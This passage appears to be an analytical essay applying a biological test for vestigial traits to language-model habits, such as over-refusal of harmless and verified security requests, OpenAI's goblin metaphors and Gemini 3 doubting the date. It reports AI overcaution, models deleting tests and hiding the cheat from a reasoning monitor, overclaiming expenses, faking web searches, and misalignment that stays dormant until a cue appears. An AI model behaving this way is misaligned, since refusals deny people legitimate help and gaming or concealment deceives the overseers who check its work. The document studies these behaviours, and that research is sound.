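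Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal tendencies are stable within a family of models, which would suggest that the habit survives from one version to the next. Their figures support this better for Qwen than for Llama. On the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama 2 refused 10.4%, Llama 3 refused 11.1%, Llama 3.1 refused 3.7% and the much larger Llama 3.3 refused 0.26%. But Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of the students' requests in the defence competition. Campbell's team counted vague answers as refusals, which explains some of the gap, but a low score on a general test doesn't guarantee that a model will help specialists.

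In one of the audit's examples, Llama 2 was asked how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. It declined to explain "how to harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama 3 refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Developers presumably trained these models to refuse hateful requests to protect the groups they attack. In this case, the model refused a member of one of those groups who was talking about their own life.

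### Questions about health

Health questions can set off safeguards meant for biological weapons. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a filter that sent basic questions about cancer from Fable to a weaker model. The weaker model may still give a good answer, so this probably harms users less than an outright refusal would.

The same article reports Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no such switch. An average like that can hide a serious problem for a few people. If one user in 50 works on drug design and the filters interrupt all their sessions, the overall rate might be only 2%. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, because the filters catch a large share of those questions.

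Safeguards can restrict dangerous requests without turning patients away. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 diverts specialised questions in areas such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model but still interprets lab results and explains symptoms. If that works as described, a patient gets help and a request about engineering a virus goes to the weaker model. But a toxicologist trying to treat a poisoning might also get the weaker model.

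### Failed cues or lost purposes

Most of these refusals look like traps, in which the cue has become misleading but the purpose remains. People still ask language models for help with breaking into computers, and stopping them is as valuable as before. In the student competition, defenders met refusals because their questions resembled attackers' questions. A model that could tell the two apart should still refuse the attackers. Hugging Face similarly complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

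Under a literal reading of the four-part test, the refusals in the competition were vestiges, because there were no attackers among the students and so the refusals had no purpose left. But this reading depends on drawing the boundary of the setting after the fact, and any false alarm becomes a vestige if the setting shrinks to the people who were wrongly refused. It seems fairer to count a setting as separate only if the developer could have recognised it in advance and treated it differently. A competition with its own registered accounts would qualify, but a few thousand requests that look like everybody else's would not.

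A better argument for calling these refusals vestiges is that they prevent very little if an attacker can download an open-weight model that gives the same help. This holds however accurately the commercial model picks out attackers. Campbell and colleagues make the related point that the harm from refusals falls on defenders, while attackers use tools that don't refuse. As open models improve, the benefit of refusing could shrink to nothing for one kind of request after another, and those refusals would become vestiges without any change in the developer's policy.

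The Hugging Face case doesn't show that this has happened. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack, but that doesn't mean it could carry one out as well as the strongest commercial models. Refusals can also stop people who lack the skill or patience to set up their own model. The argument is strongest for simple requests that any search engine could answer and weakest for the advanced abilities that Fable's filters are meant to protect.

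Some refusals probably never had a purpose. The word "payload" may well have been a useful warning sign in a public chat app, so a model that follows it too far is in a trap. The phrase "Can you help me" was never a warning sign. If Xue and colleagues are right, refusals that depend on such wording are by-products, learned alongside the useful ones because the training data didn't separate them. Their remedy should work for by-products, but it would do less for a defender whose request is identical to an attacker's, because matched examples can't teach a model a difference that isn't in the text.

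### When the reason for refusing has partly gone

Refusals of verified users under Anthropic's verification scheme are closer to a trait that has lost its purpose. One reason for training a model to refuse dual-use security work is that the developer can't tell who is asking. Under the rules published in October 2026, security professionals can prove their identity, describe their work and receive access for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis, so much of that reason no longer applies to them. If the model itself still refuses a permitted task, it is following a rule that its developer no longer wants it to apply to these customers. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce such blocks.

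Refusals can still serve a purpose even here, because a thief might be using a verified customer's account. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it requires customers to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. The refusals may therefore be a trap in a setting where harmful requests have become rare. The warning to approved customers also gives no rates, and it mentions filters and the model's own refusals together. If nearly all the blocks came from filters, there would be no trained habit to explain.

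To establish that these refusals are vestigial, Anthropic or a customer would have to show that the model learned them while the developer was still refusing everyone, and kept them after the policy changed. They could send the same permitted tasks to an older and a newer model from a verified account with the filters off, and check the training records for what each model had learned to refuse. They would also need to estimate how often thieves use verified accounts. If that almost never happens, and the model still refuses as it did when every customer was anonymous, the refusal is much closer to a vestige, like a tail that shakes without a rattle, than anything that happened to Hugging Face or the students.

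## Habits that remained after their purpose ended

Developers rarely publish records of what their training rewarded, but OpenAI did so in April 2026 for a habit much less serious than refusing. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The latest of these models mentioned them most, although OpenAI had already withdrawn the feature that started the habit.

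### A reward that favoured goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, but a few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often.

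This time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy added an instruction to be enthusiastic, wise and playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instruction alone might have caused some of that. To find out, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage adds up over many rounds of training,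 as it did for the imaginary rattling snakes.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instruction, though from a much lower level. The same weights produce both kinds of response, and nothing in the training confined the change to responses with the instruction.

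Later training could then spread the habit further. OpenAI reused some of the model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The model needn't have changed, because total mentions would fall by about two-thirds with the same weights if the people who had chosen Nerdy began to receive ordinary responses. GPT-5.5, however, never had a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

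OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. Outsiders found the instruction before they knew the reason for it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post about the instruction from 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. That explanation includes a command for removing the instruction, so users can bring the goblin references back.

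### Whether the goblins are a vestige

The habit remains although the feature is gone. The four-part test gives a less clear answer than the habit's seeming similarity to a tail shaking without a rattle would suggest.

Its first condition is that training reinforced the behaviour for some effect. OpenAI wanted playfulness and had not asked for goblins. If responses earned reward for being playful and happened to contain goblins, the goblins were a by-product, like the "I'm sorry" that accompanies example refusals. But responses may have earned reward for the goblins themselves, as a sign of playfulness. The goblins would then have had a function in training, like the long tails that Griffiths's pigeon breeders wrongly believed made their birds faster.

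OpenAI's comparison can't settle this, because responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. A better test would be to take one response that mentions "a little goblin in your code", write a second version with "a small mistake" instead and a third with an equally playful image that has no creature in it, and score all three. There is less doubt outside the Nerdy setting, because the reward never applied there, so a goblin in an ordinary answer about tax was a by-product from the start.

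The second condition is that the effect no longer brings a benefit, and the fourth is that no other benefit has replaced it. Both probably hold for someone who wants a bug fixed, though not for everybody. Some people like the goblins, and OpenAI accepts that a single one can be charming, but the problem is mostly repetition.

The behaviour clearly persisted, which meets the third condition, but this is weaker evidence of a vestigial trait than it looks. OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Goblins no longer served a purpose in the product, but the reward may have kept favouring them for part of GPT-5.5's training, and the fine-tuning data still contained them. If the reward did keep favouring them, selection had not relaxed, and the habit's persistence would be no more surprising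 than a snake keeping its rattle on an island that still has foxes.

The claim that the goblins are a vestige would be easier to defend if they survived a long stretch of training in which nothing favoured them. OpenAI could continue training GPT-5.5 without the old reward and count mentions of goblins per 10,000 responses. It would have to choose the data carefully, because a dataset filtered to remove goblins isn't neutral. Each time the model gives some probability to "goblin" and the example has another word, supervised fine-tuning slightly lowers the probability of "goblin". This is a weak form of reversed selection, so a decline on filtered data wouldn't show what happens when a habit is left alone.

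### Reasoning that the answer may not need

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that reinforcement learning fills this text with leftovers and compares them to vestigial organs.

Reinforcement learning makes an entire high-scoring response more likely, including any reasoning that contributed nothing to the answer. A line of thought can therefore become common because it tended to come before good answers. The model may also later learn to compute the answer directly from the question. The reasoning is then unnecessary, but it remains if training does not penalise it.

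Biddulph's main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model with 7 billion weights on invented applications for $5,000 loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model had to write its reasoning and then a recommendation. It earned 2 points for a recommendation that matched the rule, and up to half a point each for using the required format and for giving a valid answer. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense.

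The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. Its recommendations on 2,000 new applications matched the rule 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both people spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. In its reasoning, the model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

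At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation immediately, with no reasoning. Agreement with the rule fell to 73.6% under the original instructions to reason, and to 81.3% under instructions to give only a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was vestigial, because the model could usually follow the rule without it.

That conclusion looks weaker next to the chance level. The researchers drew the two nationalities with equal probability, so a model that tossed a coin, or approved everybody, would match the rule about half the time. Suppose that the model gets the answer from the application in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest. Its agreement with the rule is then

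k + (1 − k)/2

With reasoning, k is 99%. Without it, k is 47% under the original instructions and 63% under the modified ones. So removing the reasoning, which supposedly does nothing, made the model lose a large share of what it had learned, somewhere between a third and a half.

Biddulph attributes the drop to unfamiliar conditions, since the model had always written reasoning during training. Results from the two sets of instructions partly support this. The model wrote no reasoning under either set, yet instructions that fitted the task better recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 lost percentage points. The other 18.2 points might also be due to unfamiliarity, because answering straight away was still new to the model, or they might be the reasoning's real contribution.

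### Used, but perhaps not needed

Another of the loan experiments suggests that the reasoning did contribute to the recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, left the reasoning unchanged and had the model produce a new recommendation. Every recommendation should have flipped if only the application mattered, and none should have if only the reasoning did. About 85% stayed the same, so the recommendations depended mostly on the reasoning.

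Commenters on the post doubted that this meant much. One pointed out that the reasoning seems to end by stating whether the applicant is likely to repay, so it already contains the verdict. Another thought that the model picks an answer based on the applicant's nationality, generates reasoning to justify it, and then takes its final answer from that reasoning because this is easier than going back to one word in the application. On this view, the reliance on reasoning is an accident of a short training run and would disappear with longer or more varied training.

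Arditi then let the model add to the frozen reasoning before it answered. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. When the model was given only the first half of the frozen reasoning and wrote the rest itself, 37% stayed the same. The nationality in the application evidently kept influencing what the model wrote, and could reverse the recommendation that the earlier reasoning supported.

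All this fits a model that uses its reasoning but doesn't strictly need it. Whether it needs the reasoning depends on how well it could do without it after a little practice. To test this, someone could train the loan model on bare recommendations and count the steps until it reached 99.5% again. An untouched copy of the original chat model should get the same training for comparison, because it too would eventually learn such a simple rule. If the loan model needed 5 steps and the untouched copy needed 150, most of the earlier drop would have come from unfamiliarity with giving bare recommendations.

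Even then, the reasoning might not meet the first condition of the test, because the rule is so simple that the model may never have needed to write anything to follow it. The habit of writing some reasoning was encouraged throughout training, since the instructions asked for it and the points for format continued to the end. The content of the reasoning looks more like a by-product.

The content does seem to reflect its history in one respect. Arditi and colleagues also tried other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Training tended to make the model cite an attribute more if, before training, its answers were more often right when its reasoning relied on that attribute, and less if they were less often right. The changes were modest, and the researchers call this part of the work preliminary, partly because it is hard to judge when reasoning really relies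 on something. Still, the results are roughly what Biddulph's account predicts.

### A failed attempt before a cheat

Biddulph takes a better candidate for a vestige from an OpenAI experiment. A model had to solve programming problems, but could also get its reward by deleting the tests that checked its code. When training rewarded only the result, the model wrote a short plan to delete the tests and then deleted them. OpenAI then added a monitor that penalised reasoning that openly planned to cheat. The model wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt at the problem, ended with a vague phrase about adapting the test, and still cheated.

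According to Biddulph, the long attempt began as ordinary problem-solving. The model sometimes gave up and cheated, and it escaped the penalty when it had not announced the cheat. Those responses still opened with an attempt at the problem, so training reinforced the attempt along with the cheat. If that is right, the attempt once helped to produce correct code and persisted after cheating took over, when it no longer helped.

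Biddulph calls this explanation speculation, and nobody appears to have checked it against reasoning from successive stages of training. Biddulph earlier held that the attempt may have been there to make the monitor less suspicious. In that case, the attempt would be a co-opted trait. Deleting it while keeping the vague phrase and the cheat would test whether the monitor became more suspicious without it.

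A commenter reports a simpler experiment in which a model filed expense claims. Training rewarded larger payments and penalised reasoning that planned to lie. The model ended up consistently overclaiming while its reasoning showed no plan to lie, and it kept overclaiming when the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the loan results that the reasoning text was useless, but the commenter gives no figures, and the experiment doesn't establish that the text was ever useful.

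One objection to this idea, suggested in a reply to Biddulph, is that vestigial reasoning would mostly disappear if training heavily penalised long reasoning and otherwise rewarded only results. Biddulph agrees that it probably would. In biological terms, the penalty replaces relaxed selection with reversed selection.

How fast it works depends on how well the model can already do without the text. Suppose that the loan model loses 0.001 points for each token of reasoning. It writes about 300 tokens, so the penalty is 0.3 points. With reasoning, leaving aside the points for format, it scores an average of

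2 × 0.995 − 0.3 = 1.69

Without reasoning, it would score 2 × 0.813, or 1.63, under the more favourable instructions, so training would at first still favour writing full reasoning over writing none. This would reverse once direct answers were right more than 84.5% of the time. Training could also shorten the reasoning gradually, which would probably happen sooner.

In the OpenAI experiment, the model had begun to leave out words such as "the" and "is", as if length already mattered, yet it kept the long and pointless attempt. Biddulph admits that this doesn't fit the theory well. One possible explanation is that very long reasoning sometimes ran out of room and lost the reward, which created enough pressure to drop small words but not enough to remove a whole line of thought.

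Biddulph advises against a length penalty anyway, because it could encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, and an outsider would then learn less from reading them. Useless reasoning may also be informative, like a fossil, because it preserves something of what the model used to write before answering. If developers kept it for that reason, though, it would fail the fourth condition.

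### Models that doubt the date

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025 and could not get it to treat 2025 as the current year, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Its early replies included accusations that Karpathy was tricking it. Once it could look things up, it gave the correct date and an apology.

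An internet connection didn't generally end the habit. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using the model to edit a factual newsletter about AI. Google's instructions to the model gave the date as 18 November 2025, but summaries of its reasoning described this as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5, which existed, as made up. In another conversation, the reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 itself didn't exist.

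Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found much the same. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had first dismissed the news reports it found as satire or an alternate reality. When another prompt set the current date to 12 February 2026, the model treated this as further evidence that it was being tested. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using time and tokens on the idea that the present was hypothetical.

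A model trained on text collected up to 2024 makes better predictions if it learns to treat passages set in 2026 as fiction or forecasts, because almost all of them are. The same habit misleads the model after release, when a date in 2026 usually means that it is 2026. The error grows as the model ages, because every month takes the real date further from the training data.

Training that made the model suspicious may have added to the problem. Most of what a model is given during reinforcement learning really is an exercise that somebody has set. One commenter also wonders whether Google trained the model to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides false information or instructions in the model's input. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

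Whichever is right, the habit is more a trap than a vestige, because telling fiction from fact and distrusting planted claims are as useful as ever. A model would be better if it doubted only the false dates. Another commenter suggests the obvious remedy of teaching the model that its knowledge will be months out of date and that recent news will therefore look surprising. This would correct the cue that triggers the model's caution without removing the caution.

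Not every released model behaves as if it were being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote reasoning about being in a safety evaluation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It did this in 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal scheming, but in only 0.018% of samples from real ChatGPT traffic. This measure is narrower than general doubt about the present, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison with Gemini 3, but the result suggests that the habit is avoidable.

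### Early finishes and false searches

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this "context anxiety". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed it too. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left, giving precise but wrong figures.

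Training could easily have favoured finishing early, because a response that runs out of room before it reaches an answer usually earns no reward. Anthropic doesn't confirm this. If this explanation is true, the habit is another trap, because running out of room is still bad but the model wrongly estimates when that will happen.

The resets that Anthropic's engineers added next are closer to the biological idea. They cleared the context window so that Sonnet 4.5 would keep working. The next model Anthropic describes, Opus 4.5, no longer stopped early, but the resets stayed in place. They had lost their purpose, had no other benefit that Anthropic mentions, and had become "dead weight" that could hold the new model back. They pass all four parts of the test if an engineer's intention can stand in for training, as it can for Griffiths's artefacts. But they are ordinary software around the model,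 so engineers can delete them without retraining it.

A stranger habit appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. If they are right, training presumably rewarded the appearance of having searched. They don't identify the reward responsible, so it is impossible to tell whether later training still favoured the habit. It became more common, rising from 11 in every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.2 to about 35 by GPT-5.4.

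The same work shows how easily a test can miss such a habit. To forecast its rate before checking real use, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from an earlier model's users. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the true rate, and blame most of the error on differences between their test system and the real one. A developer who relied on the forecast could have concluded that the habit was dying out when its rate had tripled.

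### Scores on the four-part test

The last column of the table adds the question that separates a vestige from a trap.

| Habit | Reinforced for an effect? | Effect no longer a net benefit? | Persists? | No other benefit? | Worthwhile if better aimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Probably | Hardly |
| Reasoning about loans | Doubtful | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
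| Failed attempts before a cheat | Probably | Probably | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Gemini 3's doubts about the date | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.5's early finishes | Possibly | Yes | Not in Opus 4.5 | Probably | Yes |
| Browser used as a calculator | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic's context resets | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Arguments that a behaviour is vestigial most often fail on the question of what training reinforced. Among the trained habits, the failed attempts before a cheat are the most likely vestige, and old training logs may show what training reinforced in that case.

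Codex's instruction against goblins may become a vestige in the software rather than the weights. If a later model has no special tendency to mention goblins and nobody deletes the instruction, the instruction will have outlived its purpose, like Anthropic's resets.

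## What preserves or removes a behaviour in a trained model

Natural selection and mutation act on a lineage of animals in every generation, but a language model's weights change only during training. Its behaviours therefore persist for different reasons after release, during further training, and from one model to the next.

### Fixed weights after release

While a released model's weights stay fixed, its dispositions neither decay nor adapt, even if they harm users. Useless genes in animals break down at the mutation rate, but fixed weights don't mutate. No lineage of animals is like this, because animals have to reproduce, and reproduction brings copying errors and unequal success. The dormant eggs of water fleas come closest, but they are inactive, whereas a model with fixed weights may answer millions of people.

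Anyone who downloads an open-weight model in 2026 could run it in 2036 with its behaviours unchanged. Users may abandon a model that annoys them, or its developer may withdraw it, but its good behaviours then disappear along with the bad ones, which is more like a species dying out than a species losing a trait.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as "largely static" after release. One exception is Composer, which the company behind the coding tool Cursor keeps training on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, and that in one trial the method reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. Each version's weights are fixed while people use it, but a habit that annoys them can begin to lower the model's score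 within hours.

### How a reward changes a habit

Suppose that a model has only two ways of responding to a certain kind of request. It refuses with probability p and answers with probability 1 − p. Its log-odds of refusing are

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 when p is 50%, 2.2 when p is 90% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response changes z in proportion to its score minus the average score, b, multiplied by the rate at which z affects the log-probability of that response. The rate is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for an answer. Since refusals come up with probability p and answers with probability 1 − p, the expected push on z is

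p(1 − p)(r_refuse − b) − (1 − p)p(r_answer − b) = p(1 − p)(r_refuse − r_answer)

Whether training favours refusing or answering depends on the difference between their scores, not on their average. If the two score the same, training favours neither, however useless the refusal is. Harm to a pharmacist who is refused an answer affects training only if it lowers the refusal's score.

The push also depends on how often the model gives each response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%, so the push is about 250 times weaker. Reinforcement learning has to compare answers with refusals, and a model that refuses 99.9% of the time rarely produces an answer. If it generates eight responses to each prompt, more than 99% of the groups of eight will contain only refusals.

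Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the answer. The push from an example of answering is simply p, so it is strongest when the model nearly always refuses:

| Requests refused | Push towards answering from reinforcement learning, if an answer scores 1 point more | Push from one supervised example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
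| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Reinforcement learning slows down more than natural selection when the trait being removed is very common. In the simple model of reversed selection, the log-odds of having the trait fall by the same amount every generation, so reducing the trait from 99.9% of the population to 50% takes about three times as long as reducing it from 90% to 50%. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, reducing the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 50% takes about 76 times as long as reducing it from 90% to 50%. Methods used in practice can narrow this gap, for instance by dividing each score by the spread of scores in its group, which gives a rare success more weight.

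Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and multiply it by a constant, β. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the general formula for the best policy under this penalty. For a two-way choice it becomes

new odds of refusing = old odds × e^((r_refuse − r_answer) / β)

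Suppose that β is 0.05, the model initially refuses 99.9% of the time, and answering scores 0.1 points more than refusing. The odds of refusal fall from 999 to 1 to about 135 to 1, so the model still refuses 99.3% of the time, and further training would not push that rate lower. If answering scored 0.5 points more, refusals would fall to about 4%. A mildly harmful habit can therefore survive indefinitely under this penalty. Natural selection has no equivalent penalty, since it doesn't favour resemblance to an ancestor for its own sake.

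### Costs and interference

A developer can put pressure on a useless habit by making it lower the score. A length penalty does this to any habit that adds words. If the penalty is 0.001 points per token, a needless 40-token apology in a refusal lowers the score by 0.04 points. The pressure against the apology is 0.01 if the model apologises half the time, but only 0.00004 if it apologises 99.9% of the time.

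Cursor had to penalise a behaviour that its own scoring had encouraged. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example scored zero while a failure received a negative score. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

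Habits can also change when their own scores stay the same, because all of a model's dispositions depend on the same weights. A training step on a new response changes the log-probability of an old one by roughly

η × (g_old · g_new)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and each g is the direction in weight-space that makes that response more likely. The product is negative if the two directions oppose each other, so learning the new response weakens the old one. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes collision, in which one or a few forceful updates do the damage, from erosion, in which many small ones add up. Suppressing the most forceful updates reduced collision but had little effect on erosion.

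This interference can reach behaviour that seems unrelated to the training, so a habit may change even without direct pressure on it. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff against a cooperative opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The model learned to exploit its opponent. Afterwards it also made more selfish choices in other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to share a sum of money.

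A model can also stop showing a habit long before it loses the underlying ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. In one version, the grammar had six rules for expanding each symbol, and they then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of them. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing, but they could still interpret those rules in their input and use them to predict what came next. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

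A steady push changed the output quickly, while the underlying ability faded slowly through accumulated noise. After t steps at learning rate η, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt, while noise moves them about η√t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the output changes but quadruples the time until the underlying ability fades. Luo and colleagues found both patterns, as well as a similar delay in a model they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

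They also found that weight decay speeds up the slow loss. This common setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step and is the closest thing in training to mutation. If each step multiplied the weights by 0.99999, a weight that nothing maintained would halve in about 69,000 steps, just as half of the gene copies in the biological example break in 69,000 generations. But fine-tuning on 10,000 examples in batches of four takes only 2,500 steps, which would shrink the weight by about 2.5%. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to remove a useless habit during a short round of retraining.

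### How much later training erases

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training severely damages old abilities. Forgetting is a failure if the model loses its skill at mathematics, but it would be helpful if it removed a useless refusal.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, using different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left performance on older tests almost unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning often reached the same level only by losing older abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images.

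The difference fits the formula for reinforcement learning, which works mainly with responses the model already produces. Supervised examples can pull the model towards responses it would almost never have given. They also teach style along with substance, so a model trained on refusals that all begin with an apology can learn the apology too. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that fitting the style of examples can disturb old behaviour even when the examples are correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this by treating equally rewarded responses alike.

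Chen and colleagues also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Their tests included safety behaviour, because later training can weaken refusals. They attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own current responses, since removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons.

But the choice of method may matter less than how gently the developer uses it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated some of the earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In one case, the gentler version of supervised fine-tuning scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. In another, it matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially none of the old abilities. Choosing settings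 only for the new skill may therefore erase old habits by accident, and protecting old abilities may also preserve useless habits.

Developers also deliberately replay some of the old training data by mixing it into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting even at high learning rates. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Jupiter-N, a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, used part of Nemotron's original training data and responses Nemotron had generated. Replay amounts to renewed selection for whatever the old data contains. If that includes needless refusals, training will keep reinforcing them even though nobody decided to keep them.

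Gemini's over-refusal seems to have survived its later training. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares two released Gemini models with versions that were given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The released models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly on safety tests, including one that counted refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. Either the later stages put little net pressure on these habits, or they rewarded what the models were already doing. The paper doesn't claim that the result holds for other companies' models.

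### One disposition that gave way and another that held

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious or unethical answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code. A small number of examples (listed as 120 in one part of the paper and 200 in another) practically eliminated the bad answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate of bad answers to 0.5%.

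So it took at least 30 times as many examples to create the disposition as to remove it. This doesn't mean that trained dispositions are generally easy to remove, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to behave well before anyone gave it insecure code, and the harmless examples may have brought that older disposition back. If so, the insecure code had suppressed the good behaviour without erasing it, as in the artificial grammar. Wang and colleagues also warn that so little training may not remove other kinds of misbehaviour.

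Even this kind may not disappear completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero. When an added instruction asked for the answer formatted as Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

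The remaining rate is small, and the harmless conversations probably removed most of the behaviour in the coding format too. But a model trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same instruction. It gave almost none without the instruction, so mixing the data mostly hid the problem rather than removing it. A test without the original cue can therefore miss a behaviour that is only dormant, like the vigilance of moose that have never met a wolf.

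OpenAI has also tried to make good behaviour last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, on realistic problems. These problems made up 5% of its reinforcement learning, and a comparison model received ordinary training instead. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the first model kept more of its good behaviour.

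This is evidence that earlier training can make a disposition resist later training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause. The many different situations may have tied good behaviour to more of what the model does, or the extra training may just have given it a stronger starting point. It would help to know whether a useless habit would become equally resistant if a developer rewarded it across as many subjects.

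### Habits passed from one model to the next

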